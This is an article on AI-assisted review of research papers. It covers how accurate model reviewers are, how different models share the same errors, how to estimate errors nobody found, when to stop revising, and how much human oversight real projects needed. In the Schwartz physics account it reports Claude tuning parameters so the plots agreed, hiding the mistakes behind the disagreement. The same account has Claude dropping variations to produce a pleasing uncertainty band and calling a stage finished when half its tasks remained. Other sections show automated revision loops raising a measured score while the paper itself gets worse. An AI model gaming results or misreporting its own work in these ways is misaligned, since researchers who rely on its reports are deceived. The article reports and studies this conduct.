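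The scientists' most common complaint, in 54 of 260 comments on weaknesses, was that the model didn't know what was normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its fits, but the collaboration at CERN keeps that material internally and doesn't expect authors to release it. Another 46 comments said the model's demands were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

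In 37 cases the model wrongly flagged something as missing from the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the manuscript described the correction in an equation and several lines of text. Such false alarms are particularly risky when a model also revises the paper, because it may add a second, conflicting version of something already there.

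The models were best at laborious checks. Of 132 comments on strengths, 45 were about their attention to statistics and methods, and 28 were about their reading of the submitted code. One scientist was impressed that a model had compared the mathematics with the code, a comparison that took too long to do regularly by hand.

One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, roughly the same as a second human did (26%). When two scientists judged the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time and on how significant it was 60% of the time.

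Limiting the number of comments also loses valid ones. In a follow-up test judged by a model, Kim and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit from five points to fifteen. The share of the scientists' highly rated human criticisms that GPT-5.4 covered rose from 27% to 42%, and about 95% of its own points still met the standard.

### When the reviewer rejects correct work

A reviewer that finds more errors doesn't necessarily lead to a better text. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tested this on 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers, which a program could grade exactly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved each problem once and got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution without knowing the right answer. After a rejection, Flash-Lite read the criticism and revised its solution once.

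One reviewer was the model that wrote the solution, and another was gpt-oss-20b, from a different family. Both received the problem and the end of the solution, so self-review here is more like a review in a fresh session than one in the original conversation.

| Outcome | Same model | Different model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, of 48 | 41 (85%) | 27 (56%) |
| Correct answers rejected, of 52 | 18 (35%) | 1 (2%) |
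| Wrong answers put right | 9 | 12 |
| Correct answers made wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Final number correct, of 100 | 58 | 64 |

Self-review detected far more of the wrong answers than the different model did, but its rise from 52 to 58 could be due to chance. The different model rejected about half as many solutions, nearly always correctly, and its rise from 52 to 64 was significant. A third reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, could solve almost none of the problems itself. It changed no final answers and doubled the tokens used.

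The self-reviewer rejected 18 correct answers, and most of these mistakes did no harm only because the first model left 15 of the answers unchanged. It changed the other three, and all three became wrong. In one, the reviewer cited a theorem about circles to dispute a correct answer of 17, and the first model changed it to 7. If all 18 answers had been changed to wrong ones, the final score would have been 43, lower than with no review. A drafting model that follows every suggestion from a reviewer could introduce many such errors into a paper.

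The experiment is small, and the difference between 58 and 64 is not statistically significant by itself. To stay within a provider's limits, Tanveer showed the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. Even then, 16% of the different model's reviews broke off early and counted as acceptances, so that model may have been able to find more errors. Mathematics answers are also either right or wrong, while many objections to a paper are partly right. The result is still a good reason to judge a reviewer by how often its objections are correct as well as by how many errors it finds.

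### A review protocol

No study has tested the following steps together, but most of them address a failure described above.

1. **Run the automatic checks and save the version.** Scripts are cheaper than a model, and a saved version means that every reported location refers to the same text. Scripts can't replace the review, however. Sant’Anna (2026), in *My Claude Code Setup*, describes a model-written pull request that passed every automatic check with three people's names wrong and a source that did not exist. He credits a second model's review before the merge with catching what the other safeguards had missed.

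2. **Choose the most capable reviewer available, in a new conversation.** If two reviews are affordable, use a strong model from another developer for one of them. Capability seems to matter at least as much as the change of developer, so a weak outside model is a poor choice. Before uploading an unpublished manuscript, check the provider's terms and any restrictions on the data.

3. **Start with the text alone.** The reviewer then has to work from what the paper actually contains, as its readers will. Save the request, the results files and the sources for a separate review, which can find omissions and mismatches that the text can't reveal.

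4. **Give each conversation one kind of problem.** One can compare numbers and claims across sections, and another can read the cited papers. A third can use a reporting checklist for the type of study to look for missing information. Song's general review overlooked invented author names, and no system in Litvak's test asked about the missing preregistration.

5. **Ask for a complete list with evidence.** Each entry should quote the sentence, give its location, and quote whatever contradicts it. If the reviewer thinks something is missing, it should list where it looked. Allow it to report no problems, so that it has less reason to invent one, and set no tight limit on the number of findings.

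6. **Keep the reviewers apart.** Sant’Anna's most demanding reviews use several reviewers that can't see one another's work. A reviewer that reads an earlier report may simply agree with it, and the author would then count one opinion twice. Merge duplicate findings only after all the reviews are finished.

7. **Have a person decide on each finding.** That person should open the passage and the evidence, search the paper and its supplement for anything described as missing, and record a reason for each rejection. Someone who knows the field should judge complaints about method, because the models often misjudge what a field considers normal. Minor findings need reading too, since the severity labels are unreliable.

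8. **Send only accepted findings to the drafting model.** Each becomes an issue with its own pull request, and the model never sees the findings that the person rejected.

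## How much it means when several models agree

Having a second model review the reminder paper separately adds little if both models tend to miss the same things. If neither questions the methods section, an author may then trust it more than the two reviews justify.

### Two reviewers who miss the same errors

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 40% of the errors in a draft. If their misses are independent, both miss a given error 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. If their misses are correlated, the figure is

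P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m),

where *m* is the share that each reviewer misses and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 for independent reviewers and 1 for reviewers who always miss the same errors. With a correlation of 0.44, both miss 0.16 + 0.44 × 0.24 ≈ 27%. In a draft with 100 errors, a single reviewer leaves 40, a correlated pair about 27 and an independent pair 16. The second reviewer still helps, but finds about 13 more errors instead of 24.

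Models can miss the same errors because they learned from similar text, or because some errors are hard for anyone to see. In Litvak's test with planted errors, the best systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the two commercial services missed 29%, 40%, 58%, 43% and 70% of the errors. If those misses were independent, all five systems together would miss about 2 errors in 100. But every system in the test missed the same seven deletions, and another model of the same kind would probably have missed them too.

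Models can also make the same mistake, and comparing their answers won't reveal it. In Schwartz's physics calculation, three models all missed the same terms.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with answers from 71 models, they matched 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would match 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

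The 60% describes how similar the models' wrong answers are and leaves out every question that only one of the models got wrong, so it isn't a correlation of 0.6. The comparison with random choice also exaggerates the problem a little, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too.

More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, sharing a developer was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, while a model being one standard deviation more accurate than average was associated with about 5.5 points more. Using one model's answers to grade the others inflated the scores of the less accurate ones, because a wrong answer counted as right if it matched the grading model's answer. A reviewing model that shares the drafting model's misconception will likewise accept the error.

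Voting doesn't remove errors that models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but was often outvoted.

### Nine judges and two votes

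Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to asking whether a source supports a claim. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of models, averaged it over all 36 pairs, and converted it into an *effective number* of independent votes:

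effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here *n* is the number of judges, and the formula assumes that every pair has the same correlation *ρ*. It comes from the variance of an average, which is the variance of a single judgement divided by *n* if the judgements are independent, or by the smaller number the formula gives if they are correlated.

With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine models counted as 2.18 independent votes. On a second task, choosing the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44 and they counted as 1.99. Nine judges count as exactly two when the average correlation ρ satisfies 1 + 8ρ = 4.5, which gives ρ = 3.5 / 8 ≈ 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

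Kohli's panel included models as old as GPT-4o. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers. They count a vote against a trusted label as an error and apply the same formula after shrinking the estimated correlations towards zero.

| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 models from 7 developers | 0.39 | 2.18 |
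| Kohli, better of two answers | The same 9 models | 0.44 | 1.99 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open-weight models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.51 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 |

The three newest models averaged about 92% accuracy, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Numerical estimates may show a similar pattern. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 rough numerical estimates from different small models were worth 1.65 independent estimates.

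An effective number of two doesn't mean that any two of the nine judges would do as well as the full panel. It also doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right, because weak reviewers can add independence and still make the verdict worse. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the effective number rose to 3.83, but the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

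The estimates also depend on the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake, which raises the correlation. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) scored models from six laboratories on 41 questions, and the average correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.21 after the researchers revised the scoring. Many of Kohli's sentence pairs are also ambiguous, but even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.67 votes.

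#### Why a different developer isn't enough

In Kohli's panel, the average correlation between models from the same developer was less than 0.05 higher than between models from different developers. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain and colleagues found averages of 0.42 for leading models from different providers and 0.40 for Google's Gemini models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that, contrary to expectation, an auditor from another model family did not share fewer errors with the original judge.

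An author therefore can't treat a second model's approval as independent just because a different company made the model.

### Estimating how many errors nobody found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. This method, called *capture-recapture*, also works for errors. With two inspectors, it requires the number of defects found by the first alone, by the second alone, and by both, according to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017).

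Suppose reviewer A finds 12 errors in the reminder paper that a person confirms, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. A found 6 of B's 10 errors, or 60%. If A also found 60% of all the errors, the total is

12 / 0.60 = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20.

The reviewers together found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, which leaves about 4 of the estimated 20 unseen. Only confirmed errors should go into the formula, because a false alarm from one reviewer raises the estimate. With so few shared errors, chance also affects the result. Five shared errors instead of six would give an estimated total of 24, and seven would give 17.

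More seriously, correlated misses make the estimate too low. The pair who each miss 40 of 100 errors, with a correlation of 0.44, each find 60 and have about 47 in common. The formula gives 60 × 60 / 47 ≈ 77 errors, of which they have found 73, so only 4 seem to remain when 27 actually do. The reviewers overlap so much because some errors are easy for both of them, but under the formula a large overlap implies that both are thorough.

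The same thing happens with real reviews. In Song's cross-model experiment, the reviews matched 56 and 64 errors, with 35 in common. Those counts give an estimate of 102 errors, but Song had planted 150.

An author working on a real draft doesn't know the correlation. The table shows how many errors the reminder paper would contain under three assumptions about it, if A found 12 and B found 10, with 6 in common.

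| Assumed correlation | Total errors | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 9 |
| 0.44 | 57 | 41 |

The last row would mean that each reviewer had found only about a fifth of the errors, which is possible if the errors are subtle. When two similar models review the same text, the ordinary estimate is best treated as a rough minimum. If it is high, the draft needs more work, but a low estimate is weak evidence that the draft is clean.

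The estimate can also be too high when the reviewers look for different things. In one case in *PRISM* (2026), four human reviewers contributed 14 verified flaws and a model contributed 14 others. Because the two sets had no flaws in common, the formula divides by zero. Capture-recapture therefore makes sense only for reviewers with the same instructions, not for a pair in which one checks citations and the other checks numbers.

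### What disagreement is good for

A reviewer can use disagreement between models to find the claims most likely to be wrong. In Kohli's test, the panel's verdict was right on 90.9% of the 319 items on which all nine models agreed, but on only 63.1% of the other 681. Someone who reread every item with any disagreement would see about 251 of the panel's 280 wrong verdicts, but would have to read 68% of the items and would miss the 29 on which all nine models gave the same wrong answer. If nine models this accurate made their errors independently, almost none of their unanimous answers would be wrong.

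*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found the same pattern when three models relabelled 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The models' accuracy fell as their disagreement rose. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) instead measures disagreement by the probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. A low probability flags a likely error for human review, and nobody has to know the right answer in advance.

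Two models can disagree without either being wrong. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed much more on texts that also divided human readers. If two models disagree about whether a source supports a sentence in the reminder paper, the sentence may be ambiguous. An ambiguous sentence needs rewriting, since readers will probably disagree about it too.

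An author checking two models' verdicts on 60 claims could read every claim on which the models differ and a random sample of the rest. The sample gives a rough idea of how often the models agree on something false, without relying on either model's judgement. Claims that the paper's conclusion depends on deserve a human check even when the models agree.

### Making the second check more independent

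Rewording the request doesn't seem to make models more independent. In Kohli's test, different prompts and more random sampling left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. It is better to give the second reviewer evidence or a method the first didn't use.

Two models that judge a citation from memory may agree because they share the same mistaken impression of the paper. Reading the paper can correct that impression, but a model with access to it may not read it. In the astrophysics test by Zubeldia and colleagues, Claude Code could download papers but never retrieved a cited one, and it found 27% of the misrepresented citations. Skepthical, which had to read the cited papers, found 47%. Skepthical also used models from three developers, so reading the papers may not explain the whole difference.

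**Calculation and code.** A program that adds up a column doesn't depend on what a model expects the total to be. With the same detailed prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 found 55% of the mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers by reading alone and 71% when it could run code. Given the same tools but only a one-sentence request, it wrote no scripts, so the author should ask for the calculation and its output. For the reminder paper, this could mean recalculating the 9% from the appointment records with a new script written without reference to the original. But if both scripts leave out cancelled appointments by mistake, they will produce the same wrong figure.

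*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a result about the Riemann zeta function that a version of Claude produced. An independent proof later reached the same bounds by a different method. This is stronger support than a second reading of the first proof, because a faulty step in one argument need not appear in the other. In an empirical paper, a second statistical method can provide similar support if its assumptions really are different.

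Mathematicians also translated the Riemann argument into Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. If the check succeeds, the formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, no matter how many models missed a gap in the written version. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. That review was unfinished for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote in September 2026.

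Human reviewers often notice different things from models. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that people and a pool of AI reviewers flagged largely different paragraphs of the same papers. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models tended to name the same limitations as one another, while experts generally named different ones. That advantage may shrink if the person reads a model's report first. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same paper now share more criticisms than they used to, including reviews that a detector didn't flag as AI-written. The study can't establish that models caused the change, but human reviewers can easily write down their own concerns before opening the model's list.

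## Deciding when to stop revising

Another review nearly always produces more comments, whether it comes from the same model, a different one or a person. An author who waits for the comments to run out could therefore revise the reminder paper indefinitely, but stopping at the first clean report could be too early. The number of errors that someone has confirmed in the latest round is a safer basis for the decision.

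### Why "no more comments" is a poor signal

A model's findings depend heavily on what the author asks. If the author asks for errors, the model usually supplies some, even when the work is sound. In Tanveer's test on mathematics problems, the model reviewing its own solutions rejected 35% of the correct ones. If the author asks whether everything is right, the model may just agree, as when Schwartz's model "verified" formulas using coefficients that weren't in his paper. Neither new comments nor an all-clear therefore shows whether a draft still has errors.

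### Song's multi-round experiment

In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) tested whether a second round of review helps. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 short Korean items from Song's earlier work, each with five planted errors. In one condition, the review stopped after one round. In the other three, a new session reviewed the item again, with either the text alone, the text and the first reviewer's questions, or the text, the questions and answers to them. Another session of the model, playing the author, wrote the answers. The table gives averages per item, with the findings of both rounds combined.

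| Review | Real errors found, of 5 | False alarms | Repeats | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 29.7% | 52.9% | 37.6% |
| Second round with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 20.4% | 60.7% | 30.3% |
| Second round with questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 19.7% | 59.1% | 29.3% |
| Second round with the text alone | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 16.8% | 62.0% | 26.3% |

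With questions and answers, the second round added 15% to the number of real errors found and 62% to the number of false alarms, or about nine new false alarms for each new real error. The paper's tables don't support the ratio of four or five given in one passage. In half the items, the second round found no real errors. In a pilot on ten items, a third round lowered F1 further, from 27.0% to 21.6%.

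Song proposes two mechanisms. Under "false positive pressure", a reviewer that has already reported the errors it can find fills the next list with speculation. For one item, the second round produced seven new findings, but only one was real, and the others included style suggestions and hypothetical edge cases. Under "review target drift", a reviewer that sees the questions and answers starts criticising the answers instead of the text. In one pilot review, three of the four new findings were about the answers. Telling the reviewer to ignore the exchange only reduced false alarms from 11.4 to 10.5 per item.

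The evidence is fairly direct for drift but weaker for pressure. When the second reviewer was given only the text, its input didn't show that there had been a first round, yet this condition added the most false alarms. A simpler explanation is that every review produces several false alarms, so combining two reviews produces more.

The scoring also exaggerates the harm, because a repeated finding lowers precision even though an author can dismiss it in seconds. Without the repeats, the F1 gap between one round and the question-and-answer version would shrink from about 7 points to about 4. The paper dates from March 2026 and still uses figures for the first experiment that predate Song's audit. Its scores aren't comparable with those in the earlier experiments, because Song changed the program that matches findings to planted errors.

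### When asking again is worthwhile

Song advises reviewing once and trusting the answer. The alternative is to repeat the review until it finds nothing new. Which works better depends mainly on whether a person confirms each finding before anyone edits the text.

If the drafting model acted on every finding, one review would lead to 2.6 corrections and 5.2 unnecessary edits per item, by Song's figures. The question-and-answer round would add 0.4 corrections and 3.2 unnecessary edits. Long chains of unchecked edits damage documents, so a single round is the better choice.

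If a person checks every finding before acting on it, false alarms do much less harm, so the rise in recall from 53% to 61% matters more than the fall in F1. The person reads about six more findings per item, or roughly 15 for each additional real error. That is too much work for catching typos but may well be worth it for checking a paper's main result. But the author should stop asking for more once no new finding passes the check, because the model may never stop producing new comments.

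Song recommends spending any spare effort on separate reviews in parallel. Keeping only the findings that appeared in at least two of three single reviews gave an F1 of 39.3%, the highest in the study. Voting this way suits a process in which nobody will check the findings. If a person will check them, that person should see every finding, because the vote discards any error that only one review caught.

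### Rising scores in automated loops

Some systems revise a paper repeatedly and use a model reviewer's score to judge progress. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that analyses economic data, then writes and revises a paper, while a person chooses the question and decides whether to publish. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference with 100 human-written papers and 100 model-written ones. When one model scored a paper below 6 out of 10, another model revised it. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent 30 papers that ICLR had rejected or barely accepted. Over five rounds, the agent could change the code, run new experiments and rewrite the text.

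| Papers | Who gave the score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Wang, 12 papers | The model that wrote them | 4.8 | 5.9, then 6.3 |
| Li and colleagues, 22 model-written papers | A model from the same family as the reviser | 5.79 | 6.09 |
| Li and colleagues, 35 human papers | The same reviewer | 5.66 | 6.02 |
| Vats and colleagues, 30 papers | The system's own reviewer | 5.37 | 6.53 (best version) |
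| Vats and colleagues, the same papers | An outside model reviewer | 5.50 | 6.15 (best version) |

Some of this improvement is probably real. In 10 of the 12 HLER runs, the first review included a request for more robustness checks, which the system can run. By Vats and colleagues' count, their agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons. The agent improved much less when it had only a fixed instruction to criticise its own work. The outside reviewer's scores also rose, though by about half as much as those of the system's own reviewer. In LLM-REVal, human annotators found improvement in 81 of the 174 problems that rewriting could have fixed.

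That leaves 93 problems without improvement, yet the model reviewer accepted every model-written paper after at most two revisions. Scores can rise for reasons other than better research.

#### Better wording

In HLER, clarity rose by 2.1 points and novelty by 0.3. The overall score rose by 1.5, although the average of the five criteria rose by only about 1.0. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that the evaluation may be circular because the same model writes and scores the papers.

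Li and colleagues tested the effect of wording by having a model polish human-written papers without changing their content. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This was most of the gain from a full round of revision.

#### The reviewer's preferences

The model reviewer in LLM-REVal accepted 78% of the model-written papers at the first attempt and 49% of the human-written ones. But to save time, the system that produced the model-written papers used results predicted by a model instead of running the experiments. Human annotators compared 15 pairs of papers on the same topics, chosen because the model reviewer had scored the model-written paper much higher. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the model-written one in 33.3%.

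The reviewer also tended to give lower scores to human papers whose abstracts contained more negative terms, of the kind used to discuss bias, risk or limitations. This is only a correlation, but an author revising for a higher score could end up toning down an honest account of the paper's limitations. Revising until the reviewer approves can also be futile. After five revisions, the reviewer still rejected 5% of the human papers, including one that ICLR had accepted.

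#### Chance

Review scores vary from one reading to the next. Li and colleagues revised the papers with low scores, and some of these would probably have scored higher on a second reading without any changes.

The figures from Vats and colleagues use each paper's highest-scoring revision, which favours versions that got lucky reviews. Across the ten papers with full published scores, the originals averaged 5.3, the fifth revisions 5.8 and the highest-scoring revisions 6.6. Only three of the ten finished on their best score. One began at 6 and then scored 4, 4, 6, 6 and 4. If an author stops when the score peaks, the chosen version may not be better than the ones around it.

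#### What the reviewer can't see

The AppliedScientist reviewer reads only the manuscript and the literature, and is instructed not to audit the code. A new experiment with a bug therefore still adds a table to the paper and probably raises its score. Correctness depends on whether the text matches the data and sources, so a reviewer without access to them can only judge whether the paper looks right.

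The loop also resolved only 2 of 18 objections to the novelty or importance of the idea. If such an objection returns in every round, further rewriting is unlikely to settle it. The author has to decide whether the objection is justified, then either change the research or close the issue with a reason.

#### Revising to improve a measurement

*Science or Slop?* shows how a measured score can improve while the paper gets worse. Oh and colleagues put their AI-generated papers through three rounds of model review and revision and measured how far the papers remained from human ones on six features, such as repeated sentences and tables that no other section mentions. The revisions reduced the total distance from 1.780 to 1.480.

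They then gave the editing model a list of the measured flaws instead of a general review. Those flaws almost disappeared, but the argument was no better. The model also overcorrected, and the distance rose to 2.307. It dropped four citations to remove one repeated sentence. In another paper, it added references to three sections, three tables and two figures throughout the conclusion, mostly without connecting them to a claim.

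The distance between these papers and human ones on the measured features fell to 0.519 when a second model compared every edit with the original manuscript, the experiment files and the code, and reversed any edit they didn't support. In a separate test of the system's parts, removing this check brought the papers closer to the human ones, but 23% of the rounds then broke a safety rule, such as the requirement to preserve every citation and number, compared with none with the check.

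### AstroReview's stopping test

A program can stop a loop when the text and the score have both settled. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *AstroReview*, use such a test in a system that drafts and reviews proposals for telescope time. The loop ends when two conditions hold together:

- the cosine similarity between the latest draft and the previous one is above 0.90 (1 is the maximum)
- the score has improved by less than one point.

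Revision also ends after three rounds, whatever the results. Requiring both nearly identical drafts and an unchanged score before stopping earlier is sensible, because a model sometimes answers a serious criticism with trivial edits, and a score can stay the same by chance.

Wang and colleagues tried the loop on abstracts of accepted proposals for the Hubble Space Telescope. The first revision raised the acceptance rate from about 33% to 99%, and the second added less than one percentage point. The mean score changed by 0.99 points in the first revision and 0.09 in the second. The paper describes both changes as falls, so lower scores may be better on its scale. The first revision was the most useful, but its average score change was just under the one-point threshold and would have counted as stagnation under the score condition alone.

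The 99% also depends on a lenient reviewer. To test the reviewer, Wang and colleagues spoiled accepted abstracts by deleting sentences, shuffling the rest and replacing numbers with vague phrases. A single model reviewer, as in the loop, accepted 42% of them. Using several reviewers with a summary and a verification step raised this to 53%. The spoiled abstracts still described worthwhile observations, which may explain some of the leniency, but approval from a reviewer that accepts so many of them doesn't show that a text is ready.

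A test of this kind detects when the text has stopped changing, which helps in deciding when to stop automated rounds. But a text can stop changing while it still contains a mistake, as with the AMOC report. If two drafts of the reminder paper both give 12% where the data give 9%, the test won't detect the mistake, because it makes the drafts more similar.

### A rule based on confirmed errors

Suppose a person checks every finding in four rounds of review of the reminder paper, with these invented results:

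| Round | Confirmed errors | False alarms | Findings to check | Findings per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 3 | 17 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The number of comments barely changed after the second round, so the author could not use it to decide when to stop. But the work needed to find each real error rose more than eightfold between the first round and the fourth. If checking a finding takes six minutes, that is an increase from about 7 minutes per confirmed error to an hour.

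Whether an hour is too long depends on the error. Say the author would spend up to 15 minutes to remove a minor error, such as an undefined abbreviation, and up to ten hours to avoid publishing a serious one, such as a wrong main result. Another round is worthwhile if

expected value of the errors found > number of findings × time to check each one.

For minor errors, the limit is 15 / 6 = 2.5 findings per confirmed error. The third round produced five findings per confirmed error, which is over the limit, so the author can stop looking for minor errors at that point.

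For serious errors, a round with ten findings takes 60 minutes to check, and finding one is worth 600. Another round is therefore worthwhile if it has more than a 60 / 600 = 10% chance of finding a serious error. To estimate that chance, suppose there is an even chance that one serious error remains, and that each round would catch it 60% of the time. After one round without a serious error, the probability that it is still there is

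0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%.

The next round then has a 0.29 × 0.6 ≈ 17% chance of finding it, which is worth the hour. After two such rounds, the probability that the error remains is 14%, so a third would have only an 8% chance of finding it. On these assumptions, the author should stop after two consecutive rounds without a serious error.

The calculation assumes that the rounds are independent. Two reviews by the same model are not, so at least one of the two clean rounds should use different evidence. Even if the rounds were independent, there would be a 14% chance that a serious error is still in the paper when the author stops.

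As a working rule:

1. **Have a person sort the confirmed errors.** An error is serious if correcting it would change a result, a conclusion or what a reader might do, or if a cited work doesn't exist.
2. **Stop looking for minor errors when they become too expensive.** With the values above, this means more than about three findings per confirmed error. Correct any that turn up later.
3. **Keep looking for serious errors until two rounds in a row find none.** Use different evidence in at least one of them.
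4. **Start the count again after a major edit.** If a correction changes a result or a central claim, the earlier clean rounds no longer cover the passages that depend on it.
5. **Treat a limit on rounds as a budget.** PaperJury never reached its limit but still missed many major issues.

Suppose the single error in round four is that the analysis counted cancelled appointments as missed ones. A rule based only on findings per error would have ended the review before anyone noticed. The author corrects the analysis, updates the results and starts counting clean rounds again. If the next two rounds also find serious errors in the results section, redrafting that section from the output files is probably better than continuing to correct it.

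## What oversight has cost in documented projects

Few researchers record how long they spend checking a model's work. Most who have published figures let the model do the research as well as the writing, so their totals include time spent on calculations, code and proofs. None measured the time spent reviewing the prose alone.

### Schwartz's physics paper

Schwartz spent the last two weeks of December 2025 testing whether text prompts alone could get Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a publishable physics paper (Anthropic has since released several newer models). He chose a problem suited to a second-year graduate student and was confident he could solve it himself. When electrons and positrons collide, they produce a spray of particles whose shape physicists summarise with a number called the C-parameter. The standard approximations break down at one point in the C-parameter's distribution, and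 the paper had to correct the prediction there.

Schwartz first asked the leading models for the whole paper in a single prompt, and they all failed. He then had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 propose plans and merge the best ideas, which Claude turned into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude kept a file for each task and a summary for each stage so it could look up earlier results. Even this part needed supervision, because Claude declared the first stage finished after 7 of its 14 tasks and tried to merge two tasks into one until Schwartz noticed.

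By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. Before each new section, Schwartz had Claude compare the paper with its task files, and Claude often found formulas that didn't match. The draft looked professional by December 22, but when Schwartz read it properly, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree, which hid the mistakes that had made them disagree.

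#### An invented uncertainty band and a wrong formula

After a few more days of corrections, Schwartz asked Claude to double-check, and it found no further errors. He then had it add an uncertainty band to the main plot, showing how far the prediction moves when a physicist varies the choices built into the approximation. The standard method has three kinds of variation, called hard, jet and soft. Claude decided that the hard variations were too large and dropped them, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The plot looked just as Schwartz had hoped, but when he discovered how Claude had made it, he concluded that he would have to check every step himself.

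The most serious error was in the factorization formula, which splits the calculation into parts that physicists can work out separately. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Every later result depended on the formula, and it looked so natural that Schwartz didn't spot the problem right away. He needed hours to confirm that the formula was wrong. Correcting it took one short prompt that identified the faulty part and told Claude to derive a new function from first principles. A log of prompts would therefore greatly understate the work this error required, which was more than any other in the project.

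Claude also couldn't identify which checks to run on its results, so Schwartz had to name the standard ones. Each exposed bugs in the equations or the code. Claude completed each check in about five minutes, and Schwartz thinks a student who didn't know how to do them might need two weeks for each.

#### Cross-checks by GPT and Gemini

Getting the results right took about a week. Claude wrote out every calculation in much more detail than the paper needed, and GPT and Gemini checked them before Schwartz did. He treated agreement among the three as a good sign but still went through the work, and found a few places where all three had missed terms. None of them seemed able to correctly apply MS-bar subtraction, a standard convention for removing infinities from calculations in quantum field theory, and their mistakes left a stray log(4π). The models caught one another's errors, which probably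 reduced the number Schwartz had to find himself, but he still had to check calculations all three had approved to find the errors they shared.

According to the appendix to Schwartz's post, the project took 270 sessions, 51,248 messages and 110 draft versions. Claude read about 27.5 million tokens and wrote about 8.6 million. The simulations used about 40 hours of computing time, and Schwartz spent 50 to 60 hours on oversight.

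He estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a student, and describes the gain as tenfold. Two weeks is about 6 to 11 times faster than three to five months. But nobody did the project without AI, so the comparison rests on his guess. He also doesn't report how many errors he found, so readers can't calculate the time per error.

### Other first-hand accounts

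#### KAYROS

*KAYROS* (Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that plans delivery routes when travel times change during the day. Florian Rascoussier, a doctoral student, built it in about two weeks with several models, chiefly Claude Fable 5. He estimates that he put in more than 100 hours of active work and used 10,000 model calls, 2.5 billion tokens and over $4,000 in credits, a price already reduced by a promotional offer. These figures cover both the first release of the software and the initial report, and the paper gives no separate total for the writing.

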